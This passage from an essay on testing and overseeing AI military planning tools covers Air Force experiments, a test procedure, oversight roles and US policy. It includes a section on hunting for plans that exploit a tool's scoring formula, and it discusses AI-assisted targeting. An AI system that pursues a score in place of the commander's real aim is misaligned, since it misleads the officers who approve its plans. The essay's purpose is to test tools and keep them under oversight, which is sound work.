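Even if the figure is right, it covers only mission analysis, which is one step in planning. If that step takes a quarter of the total time, finishing it in 36 percent less time shortens the whole process by 9 percent. Time saved is also a measure of performance, not effectiveness. The claim about quality comes closer to measuring effectiveness, but only if the graders looked for what mattered in the later steps. A clearly written analysis that omits an important limit could get high marks and lead to a bad plan. To measure effectiveness, the testers would have to follow the teams through the later steps and compare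 their final plans, preferably by testing them against people playing an enemy that wants to win.

In a student experiment described by Small Wars Journal, a staff of 14 people took about five hours to complete a mission analysis, or about 70 person-hours. Two people using AI agents on a Palantir system took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. The AI team's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise. Because there was only one team on each side, the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the skill of the people using it. Another language model wrote the agents' instructions, so part of the objective came from a model rather than from a commander or a student.

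The speed gain may also shrink in an ordinary staff. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises, but War on the Rocks reported that group dynamics and expertise sometimes sidelined it.

### Air Force comparisons of human and AI plans

The US Air Force has published more about its own tests, a series called DASH in which companies build planning tools and officers compete against the tools. In the second test, human planners produced three plans for an air strike in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The companies had only two weeks to build the tools.

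The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. It reports that the software's accuracy was on par with that of people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the human planners also made mistakes.

According to the same account, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. These invalid plans matter if the tool ranks them first. A plan that ignores the weather can use the nearest aircraft and so look faster than any valid plan. The Air Force should therefore report how often the top-ranked plan is valid, as well as the share of all plans that are valid.

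In the third test, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans written by people, who took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The Air Force chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the human planners, one of whom had only two years' training, under stress. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the winning tool's developers had reformatted all the data and translated the text for it. Writing courses of action was also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

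The 97 percent figure is the highest score among six tools, so it may be partly luck. Suppose six tools are equally good, each producing 80 percent valid plans, and the judges score 20 plans from each. The best score would average about 91 percent by luck alone. Luck can't explain a 49-point lead, but a fairer test would rerun the winning tool on new problems, against planners working in their own field. An AI tool may well do better there too, since pressure doesn't affect its recall of facts such as a missile's range.

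Validity here seems to mean that a plan could be carried out and made tactical sense. This tests more than speed, but it doesn't show that the plan would be effective, because a valid strike can hit a target that makes no difference to the war.

A larger experiment in May 2026 used three tools in sequence to identify objects, match them with available forces and write courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one officer estimates that the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no figures for the quality of the plans. Quality matters more when tools work in sequence, because if each of three tools is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating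 military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some early results from military AI have not lived up to the hype.

### A test procedure

Before testing a tool, the staff should write down which results would rule out using it. Otherwise a command that has already paid for the software can explain away almost any bad result.

Past cases are the easiest place to start. The staff gives the tool only what planners knew at the time and checks how it ranks their options. Language models are trained on a great deal of military history, so the staff should change the names, dates and maps, or knowledge of who won may affect the rankings. The record also shows the outcome of only the plan that planners chose, so past cases are better for catching a bad objective than for proving a good one. For example, the staff can apply the formula to the record of Speedy Express and reject any formula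 that rates it a success. A tool that passes 20 varied cases could still fail on about 14 percent of such cases.

**Changing the weights** shows how much the ranking of plans depends on them. The staff can halve and double each weight, move each limit a little, and record when the top plan changes. It should also vary less obvious settings, such as the day the simulation ends. In MA-Bench, removing the weights barely changed the order of the models, probably because a model that finds the critical points also tends to find the minor ones. Military plans are more likely to do better on one measure and worse on another, as in the siege example. A small increase in the penalty for losses in COA-GPT's scoring rule can reverse a ranking. When that happens, the staff should show the commander both plans.

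The most revealing test is to look for plans that exploit the score. A few officers and programmers get the formula, the simulator and a week to find the highest-scoring plan that any sensible commander would refuse. They can start with obvious candidates, such as keeping every ship in harbour or sending them all at once. They should also run the tool's own search over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 plans, and have a second simulator and an experienced planner assess the top-scoring plan from each search. If the score keeps rising while the independent assessments level off or fall, the point where this begins shows the staff roughly how large a search it can trust.

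Reading the ten best plans together also helps. If nine of them enter the harbour on the same day, the simulator probably models the harbour incorrectly. The staff should then correct the simulator or the measure instead of banning that plan. Different people should look for flaws in the corrected version, since the original team will tend to look where it looked before.

Outside reviewers should work for neither the vendor nor the command that wants the tool. They should receive human and AI plans in the same format and length, along with the source documents, and rank them without seeing the scores or knowing who wrote them. If they regularly prefer the tool's third choice to its first, the staff should ask what the reviewers saw that the formula left out. Several reviewers are better than one, because an even split among them may mean that the purpose itself is unclear. In the MA-Bench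 check, the four planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 items.

Scale AI's NATO paper recommends testing agents through whole workflows, with missing information and deliberately falsified data. A staff should run these tests, but they mainly show whether a tool behaves reliably, and a tool can reliably pursue the wrong objective. The reviewers should include someone responsible for the operation's purpose, such as an official from the minister's office, and the staff should bring the reviewers back whenever the vendor changes the model or the simulator.

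## Deciding what people must keep in their own hands

Testing may show that a tool ranks plans badly, but that helps only if someone has the authority to change its objective or switch it off. Military officials often answer worries about AI by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a post that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote during the Iran war: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Even if this is always true, it covers only the approval of a strike or plan. People also have to set the objective, watch what happens when a force carries out the plan, and change or drop the objective if it turns out to be wrong.

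### Four roles

| Role | Question to answer | In the convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | What do we want, and what may it cost? | The minister decides that the island must hold out, and the admiral decides how many tons a ship is worth |
| Approving a plan | Is this plan acceptable? | The admiral picks the southern route |
| Watching its execution | Is the plan doing what we expected? | A staff officer learns that the island has cut its bread ration although tonnage is on target |
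| Changing or stopping the objective | Are we still pursuing the right thing? | The staff replaces tonnage with days of food in store, or the minister changes the aim |

Approving plans carefully doesn't correct a wrong objective. Suppose the admiral rejects one convoy plan in ten because it looks reckless. Each time, the tool offers the plan with the next-highest score, which is also designed to move as many tons as possible. After a month of careful approvals, the ships still carry too much coal and too little medicine.

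In Vietnam people filled all four roles, so the failures there can't be blamed on software. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites a survey by the retired general Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. They answered after the war, when it was easier to say so, but many officers must have doubted the measure at the time and still approved operations that it rewarded. An officer approving a patrol had to decide whether it was feasible and had enough artillery support, and could do that well without asking whether killing more people would win the war. The Systems Analysis office watched the results and reported errors, but it couldn't change the objective. Washington changed it in 1969, but the old measures stayed in the briefings.

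The people who monitor a plan's execution also need some independence from those who must defend the plan, because commanders in several wars shaped their assessments to suit an audience.

### Prediction and judgment

An economic argument supports keeping the choice of aims in human hands. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) starts from the observation that machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars raise the demand for petrol. Prediction is useful only with good data and judgment, which here means deciding what each outcome is worth, so cheaper prediction makes both more valuable. Georgia Tech summarises the paper's account of a decision as data, prediction, judgment and action.

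Their example in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* is an umbrella. Software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying the umbrella. If p is the chance of rain, L is how bad it is to get wet and c is the nuisance of the umbrella, the person should carry it when

p × L > c.

If the chance of rain is 30 percent and carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 1, someone who rates getting wet at 5 on the same scale should take the umbrella, and someone who rates it at 2 should leave it at home. A better forecast might change the 30 percent to 28 percent, but each person still has to decide how bad getting wet would be. In the same way, the admiral has to decide how many tons a ship is worth, because no simulation can determine that.

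Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | People can state the aim clearly in advance | The aim is disputed or depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automation works, as in routine supply and administration | People and software work together, as in intelligence and planning |
| Poor data | Automation is premature, because the software acts confidently on bad information | People should decide, as in strategy and command |

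Campaign planning may belong in the bottom right corner more often than vendors suggest. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, note that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics. They add that more data can't remove some kinds of uncertainty, just as a thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair but can't predict the next toss.

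Some people hope that AI will reduce the need for judgment. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that looks forward to "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" from political and military decisions. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, wants people to keep the moral choices but also expects decision support to base decisions on "factual analysis rather than personal judgment". An estimate that a strike will kill 12 civilians is factual analysis, but whether the target is worth 12 lives is a matter of judgment. If the software appears to have settled that question, it has used weights that already reflect somebody's judgment.

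Software could learn to predict a commander's choices from past ones when a staff makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as which unit gets fuel first. But a general makes few campaign-level choices, and software trained on the record of a general like Ewell would learn to pursue the body count. Even a perfect prediction of what a minister would decide doesn't make the minister responsible for the decision.

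Relying on judgment also has a drawback. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. If an enemy knows that a force depends on good data and agreed aims, it has more reason to plant false data or create situations that divide the force's leaders.

### When there is little time

The economic argument shows that judgment becomes more valuable, but military commands won't necessarily use more of it. A company that can predict easily but decides poorly loses money and usually notices. A command may use easier prediction to make ten times as many decisions with the same few senior officers, so each decision gets less judgment than before.

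Missile defence can leave people very little time for judgment. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. That was perhaps long enough to question the label on the screen, but too short to reconsider whether the classification rules suited a sky full of allied aircraft and very few enemy missiles, so somebody had to make that judgment before the war.

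When operations move fast, people have less time to approve an AI system's output, so more depends on whoever set the objective. This strengthens Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for human judgment about aims, but it weakens the claim that a person who approves the output is exercising that judgment.

Planning is slower, and a command has some choice about which parts to speed up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the US process for planning a day's air operations, which takes 72 hours, and think AI could shorten it greatly. Staff spend some of those hours moving data between incompatible systems, and that time can be cut without loss. But they also need time to argue about whose targets matter most, which is part of setting the objective. A command could automate the data transfer and keep a fixed period for the argument.

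### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make a person's approval nearly worthless. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice too readily.

Automation bias can also lead people to overlook what a tool leaves out. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes omission errors, in which leaders fail to act because the system made no recommendation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event. Students without the aid noticed 97 percent of those events on their instruments, while students with it noticed 59 percent. People using a planning tool could similarly overlook a good plan that the software discarded.

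*Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion among military personnel, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

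This large experiment on military personnel is evidence that soldiers don't simply do whatever a tool recommends. It is less reassuring about tools with bad data or a bad objective. The personnel were most reluctant when the expected harm was high, but a wrong record, like the one for the school in Minab, can make the expected harm look low. Explanations that make officers more willing to accept a recommendation help only if the recommendation is good.

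An experiment also can't easily reproduce the tenth hour of a shift. An Israeli officer who spoke to Abraham about Lavender said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a stamp of approval. His account and the experiment may both be right, since a person who is wary of an unfamiliar case can become careless by the fiftieth case of the day.

Defense One (2026) describes a study that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians, partly because of a suspicion that the pressures of battle would make military people trust faulty outputs more. A survey can't reproduce those pressures. The civilians came from a larger experiment in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified military targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. In that experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little relied on it too much,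 and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A one-day course for officers could therefore make automation bias worse.

All of these experiments are about accepting or rejecting single recommendations. An officer could get every one of those decisions right without noticing that the tool was ranking targets by the wrong standard.

### How many minutes each target gets

The quality of approval also depends on how much time people have. Two figures for Maven, 1,000 targets in a day and 20 people doing the work of 2,000, give a sense of scale. The first comes from the Iran war and the second from exercises, and neither reveals how many people worked on targets in Iran. If 20 people worked for 24 hours without a break, each of 1,000 targets would get

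20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 person-minutes.

With 2,000 people, each target would get 48 person-hours. The table also includes the average daily rate over the 38-day campaign and a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from the book *Project Maven*.

| Targets in 24 hours | Time per target with 20 people | Time per target with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 85 minutes | 141 hours |
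| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 48 hours |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

People need sleep, so 12-hour shifts would halve every figure. The time also has to cover all the work on a target, including finding it and choosing a weapon. If only two of the 20 people may approve strikes, each of 1,000 targets gets less than three minutes of their combined time, even if neither sleeps.

The real situation could be much better than this, because planners prepare many of the targets for the first day of a war weeks or years in advance, and software can do some checks in seconds that used to take hours. But more preparation time helps only if people use it to check the facts.

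A staff can also divide its time unequally. If 900 of the 1,000 targets appear to be far from any civilians and get five minutes each, the other 100 can get about four hours each. But the staff would be relying on the same database to identify the easy targets, and the Minab school would have been among them. The staff should therefore check a random sample of the easy targets thoroughly. If 18 of the 900 have been wrongly classed as easy, a random sample of 100 has nearly a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them.

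### What the rules require

US policy in late 2026 strongly favours speed. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department to arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts so that vendors can't add limits of their own.

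President Trump followed in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These definitions are sensible and match the roles of setting an objective, watching the results and correcting the system. But the memorandum doesn't specify who should give a planning tool its objectives or who should correct them. The obligations for which it makes commanders accountable concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy.

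The memorandum also bars companies from disabling a system the military depends on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help stop a vendor from changing a tool's objective through a software update. It also means someone inside the government must hold the power to halt a tool. There is a good democratic argument for that, since voters didn't elect the vendor, but it makes naming the officer who holds the power more important.

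The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. Software that puts a target at the top of a list therefore doesn't need the senior review that a missile selecting the same target itself may need.

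CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for targeting software, but it would be an awkward way to regulate a tool that plans convoys. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon's position that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". An operator can reasonably answer for approving a strike, but much less easily for a ranking rule they have never seen.

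NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, but no new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about changes that would compress testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. Mark Kelly, the state's other senator, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate committee approved new rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Existing law already requires the secretary to give notice of waivers of the directive (U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). But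 a planning tool that falls outside the directive needs no waiver, so this law would not bring it to anyone's attention.

No treaty deals specifically with AI planning tools. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether a person or a machine proposed it. The most relevant international commitment is a legally nonbinding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for well-defined uses, training to reduce automation bias, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

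In 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a document in Seoul that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents separately affirmed the same principle that November. Support for broader principles has been weaker. At a follow-up summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. A growing number of governments want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons, but a treaty limited to weapons could leave out planning tools, as the US directive does.

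### Adopting quickly and testing enough

Supporters of rapid adoption have a serious case. Human staffs make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In Belgrade, US officials picked the wrong building, and the databases they used to check for protected sites still had the embassy at its old address. Software that compared several sources might have caught the error. Delay also leads to deaths if an artillery unit runs out of ammunition because its supply figures are in a spreadsheet that nobody else can open. The January strategy adds that rivals are moving quickly and that soldiers' feedback can improve a tool within days.

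AI could give people more time for judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a "perfect world" in which software handles technical details while people concentrate on strategic choices and compliance with the law. This would require commands to use the saved time for those choices instead of for more strikes.

The January strategy gives them little reason to do so. It directs officials to track how fast AI systems are deployed, how much people use them, and how they affect the mission, and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission effect. Usage is a measure of performance, and data on it are much easier to collect than data on mission effect. But high usage can result from a fault in the tool. For example, officers might consult a planning tool 50 times a day because its answers keep changing.

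Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon needed to remove many old barriers, but argue that testing, staffing and legal capacity haven't kept up. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, and it hasn't expanded its staff and facilities for evaluating models to match the eight vendors now allowed on its most secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model separately.

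Kane and Chaudhry fairly criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance, but the memorandum does cover testing. It gives several officials 120 days to produce standard test methods and a strategy for managing AI risks, and it calls for a national security test range if money is available. But these methods were due in October, long after commands had begun using the tools in a war. The Barrier Removal Board also can't waive every requirement. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that program managers must meet the binding requirements of the 2026 defence act as well as the 30-day rule.

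If eight vendors each release four new models a year, and a team needs three weeks to test each one on a command's own planning problems, testing them all would take 96 weeks of work for one team. The command would therefore need two teams working almost without a break. With only one, it would have to skip some models or approve some without a full test.

The best answer probably depends on the task. A command can quickly adopt a tool that routes supply trucks and correct it in use, because its mistakes soon show. A tool that ranks campaign plans gives no such feedback. It needs tests that take longer than 30 days, but the strategy applies the same 30-day standard to both tools.

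### A record for each tool

A command can keep a short record of each tool's objective, whatever the law requires. The following record, for the convoy planner, is an invented example.

| Entry | Convoy planner |
|---|---|
| Who set the objective | The defence minister approved the aim of keeping the island supplied. The admiral valued each ship at 8,000 tons of cargo. |
| What the score leaves out | The mix of cargo, the exhaustion of the crews, and whether the enemy will ever lift the siege |
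| Which limits bind | No ship may enter the neutral strait, and no convoy may sail without a rescue ship. |
| What triggers a review | The island cuts its bread ration, the vendor changes the model, officers reject more than a fifth of the tool's first choices in a week, or the minister's approval expires. |
| Who may halt use | The admiral at any time, and any duty officer for up to 24 hours |

The record should name individuals rather than "the command", so that someone can be asked why a ship is worth 8,000 tons. The tool should display the list of omissions beside every ranking, where the officer approving a plan will see it. The staff should keep old versions of the record so an investigator can find out which objective was in force when the tool recommended a particular plan.

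CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint a responsible AI officer, who could keep this record along with a log of the tool's flaws and its users' mistakes. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units using such tools go through regular certification. The examination could include a plan that scores well but is plainly wrong, to test whether the candidate rejects it and reports the problem with the score.

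Duty officers need the power to halt a tool because they are likely to notice a problem first. They will hesitate to use it if a false alarm harms their careers, so the command should treat a mistaken halt as it would a pilot's decision to abandon a landing. The staff also has to be able to carry on without the software. If nobody has planned a convoy by hand for two years, the admiral can't realistically switch the planner off, so the staff should practise planning by hand every few months.
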